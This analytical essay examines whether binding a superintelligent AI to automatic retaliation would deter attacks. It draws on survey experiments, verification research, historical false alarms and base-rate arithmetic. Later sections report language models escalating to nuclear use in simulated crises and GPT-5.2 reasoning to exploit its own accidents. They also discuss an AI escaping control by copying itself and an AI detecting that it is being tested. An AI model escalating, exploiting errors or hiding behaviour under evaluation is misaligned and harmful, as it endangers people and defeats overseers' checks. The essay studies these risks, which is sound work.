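Every version of the scenario is set in 2030, after Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. The war in Ukraine ended in 2025, Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, and Russia still has a large nuclear stockpile. The versions differ in the threat Putin makes to keep NATO from helping Estonia.

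In an ambiguous threat, Russia warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia and adds that its radar and satellites could detect such an attack, but doesn't mention nuclear weapons. In an explicit threat, Russia says that at the first sign of missiles or strike aircraft, it will immediately launch at least one nuclear weapon at military or civilian targets in Britain and other European countries. Some respondents read that Putin would make the final decision. Others read that a computer would make it, and that Russia's AI systems would launch automatically once its early-warning systems detected the missiles or aircraft. In both cases, British and American intelligence confirm that Putin has given the order, and in the automated case, also that the system is on.

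The first study, in September 2023, recruited 800 UK adults through the survey platform Prolific. All read the ambiguous threat and answered questions about it. About half then read each explicit threat. They estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the red line, and said how strongly they would support or oppose Britain joining an attack that crossed it.

After the ambiguous threat, 35% of respondents thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line. After an explicit nuclear threat, 56% thought so, and support for crossing the line fell from 54% to 45%.

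Respondents who read the automated threat put the chance of nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher, on average, than those who read that Putin would decide. They were also more likely to strongly oppose crossing the line (20%, compared with 10.9%). Even so, support for crossing it stayed between 42% and 47% under the two explicit threats. Schwartz and Horowitz attribute this to Britain's treaty duty to defend Estonia and to a suspicion that Russia wouldn't carry out its threat.

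The sentence giving a computer the final decision may have exaggerated the contrast, because a real system might well have an override. The second study, with about 1,060 UK adults in February 2024, left out that sentence and the matching one about Putin. Automation still made the threat more credible. Its effect on support for crossing the line was in the same direction as before but was no longer statistically significant.

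The third study went to 117 British Members of Parliament in October 2024, through the polling company YouGov. With so few people, Schwartz and Horowitz had each MP read all three threats, with the two explicit ones in random order. The draft version by Schwartz and Horowitz gives the averages:

| MPs' answers | Ambiguous threat | Explicit, not automated | Explicit, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
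| Opposition to crossing the line, on a seven-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Estimated chance of nuclear use by mistake | Not reported | 26.3% | 28.2% |

Automating the threat changed the MPs' estimates of the chance of nuclear use by only about half a percentage point, which is indistinguishable from zero. But they were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated.

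The MPs became more cautious without believing the threat any more than before, which fits poorly with the theory that automation works by making a threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. The MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates, since nobody can bargain with a computer, and so preferred to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought an unprecedented machine would give them a better excuse to give voters for backing down. The effect could also be due to chance, because it is only 0.18 points on a seven-point scale in a sample of 117 people.

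In the same sample, moving from the ambiguous threat to the explicit one raised opposition by 0.39 points, about twice as much as automation did. A government that wants to sound more convincing can achieve most of the gain by saying what it will do, without automating retaliation.

### The fear of accidents

In the first study, automation also added more than 13 percentage points to respondents' estimate of the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon by mistake even if NATO stayed behind the line. The MPs' estimates did not differ significantly. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident might help the country making the threat, since a frightened target may back down.

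It could also weaken the threat, because a target that expects to be punished anyway has less reason not to attack. The attacker from the first section gains 5 by attacking and loses 20 if punished. If *p* is the chance of punishment after an attack and *q* is the chance of being punished by mistake without attacking, then attacking yields 5 − 20*p* on average and not attacking yields −20*q*. The threat therefore works only if *p* exceeds *q* by more than 25 percentage points.

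Automation raised the public's estimates of *p* and *q* by about the same amount, so the gap between them hardly changed. By this measure the automated threat shouldn't have deterred any more people, but strong opposition to crossing the line nearly doubled. Respondents may have thought that backing down would end the crisis and with it the danger of an accident, or they may have found the machine alarming and not subtracted one estimate from the other.

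### How far the surveys carry over

Survey respondents face no consequences for being wrong. A meta-analysis of 162 paired experiments, which Schwartz and Horowitz cite, found that elites and the public usually respond in the same direction, but an MP filling in a questionnaire is not under the pressure a prime minister would face in a crisis. All three studies also used one scenario, with one country making the threat and another country's citizens judging it.

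In that scenario, Russia used the threat offensively, to protect a conquest, whereas a state would bind a superintelligence to deter attacks on itself. Most people already expect a nuclear-armed country to retaliate after a devastating attack on its own territory, so automation might add little credibility there. It might add more where retaliation is doubtful, as after a serious cyberattack. Schwartz and Horowitz think this is plausible, but they didn't test it.

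The most generous assumption was that respondents had an intelligence report from their own side's spies confirming that the order was real and the system was on. A real government would have to work that out for itself.

### Proving that the commitment is real

To be deterred, a rival has to believe that the AI would retaliate, that nobody can quietly remove the commitment, and that the retaliation would succeed. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a government could help convince the rival by demonstrating the system, announcing it publicly, or describing it to the rival in private. A demonstration can show that the AI is able to strike, but it is weaker evidence that the AI would strike a real target.

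Public promises work by giving leaders something to lose if they break them. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examined how the United States might convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them. They doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary. Voters seem even less likely to punish a leader who secretly unplugged a machine that might start a war. Patell and Guest also point out that a country's intentions change as its leaders do, so even a sincere promise may not last. An AI that stayed in operation through several governments would solve this problem, provided none of them could reprogram it.

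A government doesn't have to prove conclusively that its machine is real. With the numbers in the first section, an attacker holds back if it sees about a one-in-five chance that it is. But if partial belief is enough to deter, governments have a reason to bluff. A fake system that rivals half believe in would deter nearly as well as a real one and could never misfire, so a sensible government might prefer the fake. Its rivals can follow the same reasoning, and will discount any announcement that it has built a real one.

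#### Reading the program

Game theorists have studied an idealised way to make threats believable, in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before acting. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes CliqueBot, which cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against every other program. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If both submit CliqueBot, both cooperate, and neither can gain by switching to another program. The threat to defect, which has much the same form as a pledge to retaliate, is believable because it is written in the code.

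The early versions of this idea are brittle because they require the two programs to match exactly, as *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes. A CliqueBot will treat its twin as an enemy if the twin's code has one extra character. Later versions run the other program to see what it does, which also works when the code is hard to read. It would be strange for a retaliation system to allow this, because a rival with a working copy of the AI could privately test one attack after another until it found one that didn't trigger retaliation.

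According to *Conditional Recall* (2025), letting the other side read the code also fails as a commitment if they can't inspect all of it or if the owner can change it afterwards. A superintelligence would probably have both problems. If it resembled today's systems, it would consist of some ordinary software around a neural network, whose behaviour depends on an enormous number of learned values called weights. Inspectors could read the ordinary software and confirm, say, that a signal from the AI would start a counterattack without human approval. But they couldn't tell from the weights whether the AI would ever send that signal, because nobody yet knows how to reliably predict a large network's behaviour from its weights alone.

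#### Testing the AI and watching the hardware

The alternative is to test the AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that good tests may require repeated experiments and further training of the model, with direct access to the weights so that the owner can't tamper with the results. A government would be reluctant to give an enemy's engineers such access. The same report suggests that the two sides might jointly build an "evaluations bot" to run the tests, if they could make one that was competent, trustworthy and hard to fool. Even then, the results might not show how a superintelligence would behave in a war, because it might be able to tell that it was being tested.

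The inspectors would also need to know that the AI they tested was the one connected to the weapons, and that no second AI could overrule it. The owner could keep the weights in a single, heavily secured data centre, or encrypt them so that only certain chips can run the model, although those chips may not be secure enough. An AI confined to one known building is easy to verify but also easy to bomb. A second-strike system needs copies in many places so that some survive an attack, but the owner could secretly alter each extra copy.

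Most verification research has an easier goal than checking a retaliation pledge. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), for example, sets out six layers of checks, using tools such as sensors on AI chips, to establish whether large-scale AI development and use follow agreed rules. That might show a rival that a particular model was running on particular chips, but a retaliation pledge is about what the model would do later, in circumstances nobody has seen.

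*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) is more hopeful about using machines to make commitments. It lists trusted hardware, cryptography and smart contracts (programs that carry out an agreement automatically once its conditions are met). A smart contract is convincing when it already controls what is at stake, such as a deposit that one side forfeits if it cheats, but an attacker is unlikely to leave a deposit.

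#### Showing the weapon without showing how to break it

A rival needs some idea of the system's sensors, communications and weapons to believe that the penalty would arrive, but the same information would help it disable them. Schwartz and Horowitz's draft cites war games that Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues ran with military officers, officials and academics from around the world. Many players who could exploit a cyber weakness in their opponent's nuclear command system chose to do so. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the groups with this ability went on to launch a nuclear attack. Disconnecting the system from the internet would not fully protect it, since the Stuxnet cyberattack damaged an Iranian nuclear facility that was disconnected.

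Missile submarines partly solve the problem of demonstrating a nuclear deterrent without exposing it to attack, because a country can test the missiles in public and still hide the boats. Hiding copies of an AI may not protect them, because they would probably share software. A rival that found an input that confused or paralysed one copy could use it against all of them at once, without knowing where they were.

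Generous, Cook and Pruet, researchers associated with Los Alamos National Laboratory, worry in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (2025) that AI will find ways to defeat existing deterrent forces faster than governments can modify them. They propose preparing many different means of retaliation, including some that the United States developed but never deployed, and they accept that this could start an arms race. This variety makes it more likely that some retaliation would get through, but it deters a rival only to the extent that the rival knows or suspects that the extra weapons exist.

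A rival might also be afraid to tamper with an automatic retaliation system. The Washington think tank CSIS warns in *Algorithmic Stability* that a state trying to counter an adversary's algorithms could blind the adversary and so set off a dead hand. That fear would partly protect the system and give the rival a strong reason to learn exactly where the system's AI was and what it did.

### Seven conditions for deterrence

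Suppose a government solved all this and had a bound AI that rivals believed in. Whether the threat then worked would depend on who was thinking of attacking. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, drew up a useful checklist in *Refining MAIM* (2025), its critique of the proposal to deter AI projects by threatening sabotage. For deterrence to succeed:

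1. Nobody can carry out the unwanted act without crossing the red line.
2. The deterrer can monitor the red line.
3. The deterrer can communicate it clearly.
4. The other side believes that the deterrer is able to carry out the threat.
5. The other side believes that the deterrer is willing to.
6. The penalty outweighs what the other side would gain.
7. The other side responds to costs and benefits.

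Binding an AI to retaliate mainly helps with the fifth condition. It also helps with the fourth if the AI can survive an attack on the government, but it doesn't help with the others.

MIRI applied the list only to the United States and China. The table extends it to other attackers, which involves some guesswork. It omits the fifth condition because a believable binding would satisfy that condition in every column.

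| Condition | A state | A terrorist group | Someone who expects never to be identified | An AI outside human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No attack without crossing the line | Mostly, but small steps may stay below it | Mostly | Mostly | Uncertain |
| 2. The line can be monitored | Usually | Often, though perhaps late | The damage can, the culprit can't | The damage can, the culprit perhaps not |
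| 3. The line is clear to the attacker | Yes | Perhaps | Yes | Probably |
| 4. The deterrer looks able to punish | Unless the state can disable the system | Doubtful, with few targets | No | Doubtful, if copies survive |
| 6. The penalty outweighs the gain | Usually, except for a desperate state | Often not | Yes, if the penalty ever came | Depends on its goals |
| 7. The attacker responds to costs | Yes | Varies | Yes | Unknown |

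#### States

States are the most promising targets for deterrence. They have territory, armies and economies to lose, and they employ people to analyse other governments' threats. The red line is also easier to draw than in MIRI's case, where the forbidden act was building a dangerous AI. Progress towards such an AI comes in small steps, none of which clearly calls for a response. An attack that blacks out a country is harder to miss, although a patient enemy could still spread the damage over many smaller attacks.

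Governments already make threats of this kind without automating them. In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, as Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. It is unclear whether anyone believes this threat, and automating the retaliation could make it more credible.

The sixth condition fails for a state that fears the consequences of waiting. Patell and Guest note that a government might accept the risk of nuclear war to stop a rival whose AI threatened its survival. In the running example, suppose a state expects to lose 15 by doing nothing, because its rival will soon dominate it. Attacking still brings 5 − 20*p*, so even if retaliation is certain, the state gets −15, which is no worse than waiting. A country that has a superintelligence to bind is also the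 most likely to cause this fear.

#### Terrorist groups

Even certain retaliation may not deter a small group with little to lose. A group with a headquarters, a bank account and a town under its control has more to lose, and may respond to threats much as a small state would. But a group that hoped to start a war between two governments it hated would welcome retaliation, so making retaliation automatic would make an attack more attractive to it.

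A state that shelters or supplies such a group is easier to deter, as long as the red line covers what its clients do. The threat might then persuade the state to keep dangerous AI from the group. This would not work against a group that has no sponsor and can use a freely available model. Generous and colleagues see no sign so far that AI lets individuals or small groups threaten a nation's survival, but they admit they have found no satisfactory response if it does.

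#### Attackers who expect never to be identified

Generous and colleagues say that an aggressor holds back only if it thinks it might be caught. MIRI's list has no separate entry for the chance of being caught, presumably because it was written with two known rivals in mind. In the first section's example, an attacker with a one-in-five chance of being identified still came out ahead, even though retaliation was certain if it was identified.

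The government could threaten a harsher penalty, but in that example the penalty would have to rise from 20 to more than 25, which would make punishing the wrong party even worse. Or the government could get better at identifying attackers, which would strengthen human threats as well as automatic ones.

A superintelligence's reputation might help deter attackers who hope to stay hidden. An attacker could no longer count on staying hidden if they believed that the AI would eventually identify them and would still retaliate ten years later. But attackers would have AI too. Wildeford and Delaney expect advanced systems to be able to imitate another country's coding style and communications, and Generous and colleagues fear that AI-made disinformation will hide an attacker's identity. The threat would deter only those who thought that the AI would identify them despite such deception.

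#### An AI outside human control

Generous and colleagues are pessimistic about deterring an AI that has escaped human control. Deterrence works only if the adversary notices threats, weighs consequences and changes its behaviour, and they doubt such an AI would share human incentives. Once it could copy itself and secure its own computers and electricity, sanctions, lawsuits and even force might stop working.

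They may be a little too quick to rule out deterring the AI. They describe it as self-preserving, so it would have a reason to avoid whatever might destroy it, and it might weigh consequences more carefully than any government. Finding a penalty is harder. An AI with a thousand copies loses little when a missile destroys one data centre, and nobody can threaten what it values without first knowing what that is. If its operators are only pretending to have lost control, the government also has to decide whether to punish them or the AI.

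Experiments with present-day AI provide very little evidence on this. In a study described in King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, AI models played national leaders in simulated nuclear crises. Tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of the games, and 76% reached the stage of strategic nuclear threats. The prospect of nuclear war evidently did not inhibit the models much, but they were playing roles and had nothing of their own at stake.

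An automatic threat could still influence the people who build and run powerful AI. If an attack by an escaped system would bring retaliation on their country, its government would have more reason to insist on good security. But the threat could at most make an escape less likely, because the people it would target never meant to attack anyone.

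## How often would it retaliate by mistake, and when does that outweigh the deterrence?

Attacks serious enough to justify automatic retaliation are rare, so a retaliation system might run for decades without detecting one, and on any day in that time it could retaliate by mistake.

### Why a good detector is usually wrong

Suppose a country faces a 0.5% chance of attack each year. Its detector catches 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on only 0.1% of quiet days. These numbers are illustrative, but most buyers would probably be happy with such a detector. In an average year it produces:

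- 0.005 × 0.99 = 0.00495 correct alarms, or about one every 200 years
- 365 × 0.001 = 0.365 false alarms, or roughly one every three years

Correct alarms therefore make up 0.00495 ÷ (0.00495 + 0.365), or about 1.3%, of all alarms, so false alarms outnumber them by about 74 to 1.

People who hear "99%" tend to expect the reverse. Statisticians call this the base-rate fallacy, or judging evidence without considering how common the thing it points to is. Astronomers looking for alien transmissions have the same problem. *Provocative radio transients and base rate bias* (2012) describes a hypothetical search in which an algorithm sorts a million signals, ten of them artificial, and misjudges 0.1% of each kind. It would flag the ten artificial signals along with about 1,000 natural ones, so a flagged signal would have about a 1% chance of being artificial.

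The problem is worse for cyberattacks, because software that guards a network may examine every packet of data. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that false-alarm rates had fallen only about tenfold in nearly twenty years, while the volume of data had grown by much more. It also cites a survey in which 37% of senior security executives at large companies received more than 10,000 alerts a month.

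The chance that an alarm is correct depends heavily on how likely an attack is to begin with. If a crisis raises the chance of attack to 1% on a given day, an alarm from the same detector is about 91% likely to be correct. This is a good argument for Lowther and McGiffin's plan to switch to automatic mode only in a crisis. But crises also produce more false alarms, because forces disperse, hold exercises and jam each other's radar. If false alarms become ten times as common, the chance that an alarm is correct drops to 50%.

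Independent sensors help much more. Suppose the system counts an attack only when two detectors of the same quality agree. If their errors are unrelated, both will give a false alarm on only one quiet day in a million, or about once in 2,700 years. The pair still catches 98% of attacks, and about 93% of its alarms are correct. *SNEWS* describes a network of supernova detectors that requires several detectors to respond within seconds of each other. Each detector may give a false alarm as often as once a week, but the network's target is one false alert a century.

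Requiring two detectors to agree works only if their errors are unrelated. If one in 20 of a detector's false alarms has a cause that also sets off the other, the share of alarms that are correct falls from 93% to about 21%. The common cause might be a communications line, a software update or a real event that resembles an attack. It could also be the superintelligence itself, because if it misinterpreted a thousand sensors in the same way, they would offer little more protection than one.

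### The break-even rule

A system that sometimes retaliates by mistake could be worth having if it prevented enough attacks. Let *d* be the amount by which automation lowers the yearly chance of attack, *f* the number of serious false alarms a year, and *h* the chance that the system retaliates after each one. In an average year, automation prevents *d* attacks and adds *f* × *h* wrongful retaliations. If a wrongful retaliation is as bad as an attack, automation helps only when *d* is greater than *f* × *h*.

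Suppose automation lowers the yearly chance of attack from 0.5% to 0.3%, so that *d* is 0.002. With two serious false alarms a year, the system must fire on fewer than 1 in 1,000 of them to reduce the overall risk. Over 50 years it would face 100 false alarms. If it fired on exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of at least one wrongful retaliation would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. Over the same period the chance of an attack would fall from 22% to 14%. The chance of an attack or a wrongful retaliation would still be 22%, the same as without automation.

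The figure of two false alarms a year has some basis in history. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), an investigation for the Senate, lists three occasions between October 1979 and June 1980 when false indications led to a threat assessment conference, the level of alert that brings in senior commanders. There were none earlier in 1979, so the rate over those 18 months was about two a year. The fall in the chance of attack has no such basis, because the British surveys measured what people believed about an imaginary threat, and nobody knows how many real attacks an automatic system would prevent.

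The next table varies the inputs, all of which are illustrative.

| Case | Fall in yearly chance of attack | Serious false alarms a year | Harm from a wrongful retaliation (an attack = 1) | Break-even chance of firing on each false alarm | Chance of a wrongful retaliation within 50 years at break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.2 points | 2 | 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% |
| Stronger deterrent | 0.4 points | 2 | 1 | 1 in 500 | 18% |
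| Weaker deterrent | 0.05 points | 2 | 1 | 1 in 4,000 | 2.5% |
| Worse mistakes | 0.2 points | 2 | 2 | 1 in 2,000 | 4.9% |
| Milder penalty | 0.2 points | 2 | 0.1 | 1 in 100 | 63% |
| Many more alarms | 0.2 points | 100 | 1 | 1 in 50,000 | 9.5% |

In the "milder penalty" row, the system can be wrong fairly often because it only freezes assets, but a milder penalty would probably also deter less, and the victim of a mistake might respond with something worse. The "many more alarms" row is closer to cyber defence, where the required accuracy quickly becomes very high.

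Human leaders might also retaliate by mistake, so the rule should count only the mistakes that automation adds. If people would fire on 1 in 2,000 false alarms, the machine in the starting case could fire on up to 3 in 2,000. But a rival that copied the system would add its own mistakes. If both countries ran systems at the 1-in-1,000 limit, the chance that at least one of them would retaliate by mistake within 50 years would be about 18%.

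Mistakes also make the threat a weaker deterrent, as the previous section showed, so *d* shrinks as *h* grows.

### What stopped past false alarms

Most false alarms never reach the president. Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine conferences to look at sensor readings in 1979 and the first half of 1980, and 147 to evaluate possible threats to North America. There were also four threat assessment conferences in that period, one of them about a real Soviet training launch. The final stage, a missile attack conference that includes the president, had never been held.

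In November 1979 someone accidentally fed simulated data into the live computers of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks. The screens showed a mass raid. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, an official woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, who was about to call Carter when he learned the alarm was false. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* reports that NORAD recognised and corrected the error in three minutes. If both accounts are right, the correction may have taken longer than that to reach the White House.

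At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles, showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC's duty controller sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display cleared, and then showed land-based missiles as well. Hart and Goldwater report that officers at all the command posts decided within minutes that the data were wrong, because the satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers didn't follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different attacks.

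A faulty chip had been randomly replacing zeros with twos in a message that NORAD sent continuously to test its communication lines. Three days later, NORAD deliberately reproduced the fault, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

A program could have made all three of the officers' checks. But SAC's instructions at the time were to alert the bombers at any indication of an attack. The officers consulted the sensors on their own judgment, and SAC only later told the duty officer to compare NORAD's data with the sensors before alerting the bombers. An automatic system built to the earlier instructions would have treated the twos as real.

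Hart and Goldwater insisted that the United States had not been close to nuclear war. GAO, the auditing arm of Congress, testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The two judgments are compatible, because the crews did start their engines, but several human decisions still separated that from an attack. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, told Carter in a 1980 memo reported by Time that he expected the automated parts of the system to mislead people occasionally, but saw no chance that anyone would act irreversibly on ambiguous computer data. Automatic retaliation would remove the people his assurance depended on.

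In September 1983 the Soviet Union's Oko satellite system reported five American missiles. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, call this the most famous near-accident involving automation. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported the alarm as a malfunction. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and that he didn't trust the new system. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had apparently confused the satellites.

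The physicist Max Tegmark writes in *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (2015) that a computer in Petrov's place would have followed protocol. That is probably true of Petrov's protocol, although a programmer could have told the computer to distrust warnings of very small attacks. And if Petrov had reported an attack, his superiors would still have had to decide how to respond.

In January 1995 Russian radar crews detected a rocket rising off the coast of Norway that looked like a submarine-launched missile. It was carrying instruments to study the northern lights, and Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice hadn't reached the crews. The alarm reached President Yeltsin and his nuclear briefcase. After several minutes the rocket's path showed that it wasn't heading for Russia.

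Better sensors would have prevented the 1983 alarm and perhaps made the 1980 one easier to dismiss. They would not have prevented the 1995 alarm, because there really was a rocket, and more sensors would only have confirmed it. The same is true of the Soviet training launch in March 1980, when one of four missiles produced an unusual warning. A power cut or an outbreak of disease can also be real without being the result of an attack.

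In all of these cases, people used information that arrived over a few minutes. A system that retaliates quickly gives up some of that time. Hart and Goldwater also wanted to keep the job of deciding whether the country was under attack separate from the job of responding. If an AI did both, nobody would check its first conclusion.

The human record is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that people meet the 1-in-1,000 standard either. Even if each of the 147 possible threats in Hart and Goldwater's count was a real test, handling all of them correctly would still be statistically consistent with an error rate of up to about 2%. Most were probably easy to dismiss, which weakens the evidence further.

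### When the operators trusted the machine

On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado aircraft returning to base, killing both crew members. This happened even though the battery's operators could have chosen not to fire.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains how a Patriot battery came to shoot down the Tornado. As the aircraft began its descent, its flight path matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The criteria were very broad because the programmers had based them on missiles from all over the world rather than on those Iraq was known to have. The battery sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but the Tornado's equipment had a fault, probably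 a power failure, that its crew didn't know about. The battery lacked the codes to try another kind of query. Its main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew had limited information about other aircraft nearby.

The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They had learned in training to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they fired. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its path changed.

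A second Patriot error killed the pilot of an American F/A-18. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study for the US Army Research Laboratory, counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units during the invasion. Nine hit enemy missiles and two hit friendly aircraft, an error rate of 18%.

The system looks very accurate, though, when its mistakes are measured against the number of friendly flights. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reported about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft, so the Patriots shot down about one aircraft for every 20,000 flights. But there were only nine enemy missiles, or one for every 4,000 or so friendly flights, which is an example of the base-rate problem. The Board noted that 60 batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very unlikely failure had many chances to occur.

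Hawley traces the errors back well before 2003. Operational tests had already shown that the Patriot computer could misclassify aircraft. The developers never fully fixed the problem, and the crews' training didn't include the warning. An Army general who asked for the study worried about the operators' "absolute trust in automation".

Operators can independently check a machine's judgment only if they have their own information and some reason to doubt the machine. The Patriot crew had little of either, and their screen showed a missile, so they naturally agreed with the computer.

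The comparison with the Patriot is limited because the Patriot is a defensive weapon. A crew that waits too long may die, and the same largely automatic protocol probably stopped all nine enemy missiles. Retaliation is usually less urgent because it can't undo the attack. A government that could retaliate just as effectively the next day has much less justification for deciding within a minute.

### Two automatic systems facing each other

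The mistakes considered so far involve only one automatic system. If the target also has one, a small mistake could escalate before anyone understood it.

Suppose two countries program their systems to answer a cyberattack in proportion, but each system overestimates the damage it has suffered by 20%. Country A's system mistakes a software fault for a minor attack and disables a few of Country B's servers. B's system responds in proportion to its overestimate, and A's system does the same in return. After 20 responses, the attacks are about 38 times as large as the first. If each response takes a second, this happens in 20 seconds. Both systems will have followed a rule that sounds fair, and each side will have records of the other escalating.

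The escalation would die out if each side deliberately answered with less than it thought it had received. If each response did 80% of the damage actually received, the twentieth would be about 1% of the size of the original attack. But this restraint weakens the threat, and a government that has bound its AI in order to look tough may not want to announce it.

The usual analogy is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones share index lost almost 1,000 points, much of it within minutes, and then recovered most of the loss. American regulators found that a large automated order to sell futures helped start it. The program handling the order sold in proportion to trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and resold them to one another, which increased the volume and made the first program sell faster. None of these programs was designed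 to crash the market.

The futures price began to recover after the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds, and exchanges later cancelled some of the worst trades. The analogy understates the danger in this respect, because two hostile states have no authority above them that can pause both sides, and nobody can undo an explosion.

In other respects the analogy with trading programs is too alarming. Trading programs interact very quickly all day, whereas missiles take minutes to arrive and armies take longer to move. Governments can also use those minutes to talk to each other, if they have left themselves a way to stop the machines. The analogy fits cyberattacks best, and it fits a nuclear exchange mainly in the decision to launch.

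### Could better AI solve the problem?

Much of this evidence comes from crude machines, and a defender of automatic retaliation can fairly object that a superintelligence would do better. It could have immediately compared NORAD's message with the satellite data, and noticed that a supposed missile over Kuwait was on the route that returning aircraft used. If it cut the false alarms in the first example by a factor of 100 and still caught 99% of attacks, about 58% of its alarms would be correct, up from 1.3%. It might then investigate the remaining alarms before firing, which would also lower *h*.

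This reply is plausible but would be very hard to verify. Engineers measure a detector's errors by testing it on cases where they know the answer. They have plenty of quiet days to test it on, but no examples of a large AI-enabled attack on a country, and few of the serious false alarms that would be most informative. To be 95% confident that a system is triggered by fewer than 1 in 1,000 serious false alarms, they would need to see it handle about 3,000 of them without a mistake, which would take 1,500 years if two happened each year.

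Simulations could supply the 3,000 alarms in an afternoon, but they would cover only the kinds of error that a person or another AI had thought to include. A simulation of the 1980 warning system would have helped against the faulty chip only if it had included a chip that wrote twos. Even finding a weakness may not be enough. Tests revealed the Patriot's, but crews went to war without knowing about it.

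Real systems also lag behind the best technology. The NORAD computers in use in 1980 belonged to a project that began in 1968. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* blamed poor management and an attempt to adapt inadequate computers to the job. A government might manage its superintelligence better, but it would be odd to assume that it will when calculating the risk.

Even a very capable AI would have to trade the risk of punishing an innocent country against the risk of letting an attacker go unpunished. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2018) models an intelligence analyst who must choose between warning a leader now and waiting for more evidence. The right moment depends on how likely an attack is, how much harm each kind of error would do, and how long the leader needs to respond. For retaliation, these factors strongly favour waiting. If punishing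 an innocent country does ten times as much harm as punishing a guilty one does good, the AI should be at least 91% sure before it acts. Requiring more certainty would prevent more mistakes, but it would also let more attackers escape punishment, and attackers who knew this would be harder to deter.

Enemies may also feed the AI false data, and its false-alarm rate on ordinary days is weak evidence of how well it would handle a deception designed by another AI.

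### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have some evidence of how present-day AI behaves in a crisis, from games in which language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, play national leaders. This evidence concerns the decision to escalate, not the detection of attacks, and it bears on *h* in the break-even rule.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment of this kind. In each simulation, copies of the same model controlled eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days, choosing each day from 27 actions that ranged from diplomatic visits to nuclear strikes. Some simulations began with an invasion or a cyberattack, and others began peacefully. All five models tested showed some escalation, in hard-to-predict patterns, and most escalated even from the peaceful start.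 In rare cases they used nuclear weapons, and some of the reasons they gave were deterrence or the advantage of striking first.

The models in that study, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, are now several generations old, and one was a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training. Rivera and colleagues warned that the wording of their instructions to the models probably affected the results. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) adapts the study's method to examine whether models' military decisions create legal and moral risks.

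*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and a more elaborate game. This is the King's College London study in which 95% of games involved tactical nuclear weapons. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 two-player games totalling 329 turns. Both sides moved at the same time. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement.

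Payne also built accidents into the game. Whenever a model took a nuclear-level action, the game had a 5–15% chance of replacing it with one up to three steps more extreme. The model was told about the accident, but its opponent was shown only the resulting action. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games. Models sometimes tried to take advantage of their own accidents. In one game, GPT-5.2 reasoned that its opponent might now think it unpredictable, and that this was an opportunity.

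Three moves by the models reached all-out nuclear war, the top of the scale. Gemini chose it deliberately once. According to Payne's main text, the other two were accidents in which GPT-5.2 picked a lower step and the game raised it to the top. Some of his footnotes, however, describe them as GPT-5.2's own choices. If the main text is right, the accidents could lead to all-out war because GPT-5.2 had already escalated most of the way. A false alarm is likewise most dangerous when both sides are already close to firing.

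Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear threats and strikes. No model ever chose one of the eight options that involved conceding or surrendering.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Retaliation systems normally operate under time pressure, and a test that left it out would have made the model look quite safe.

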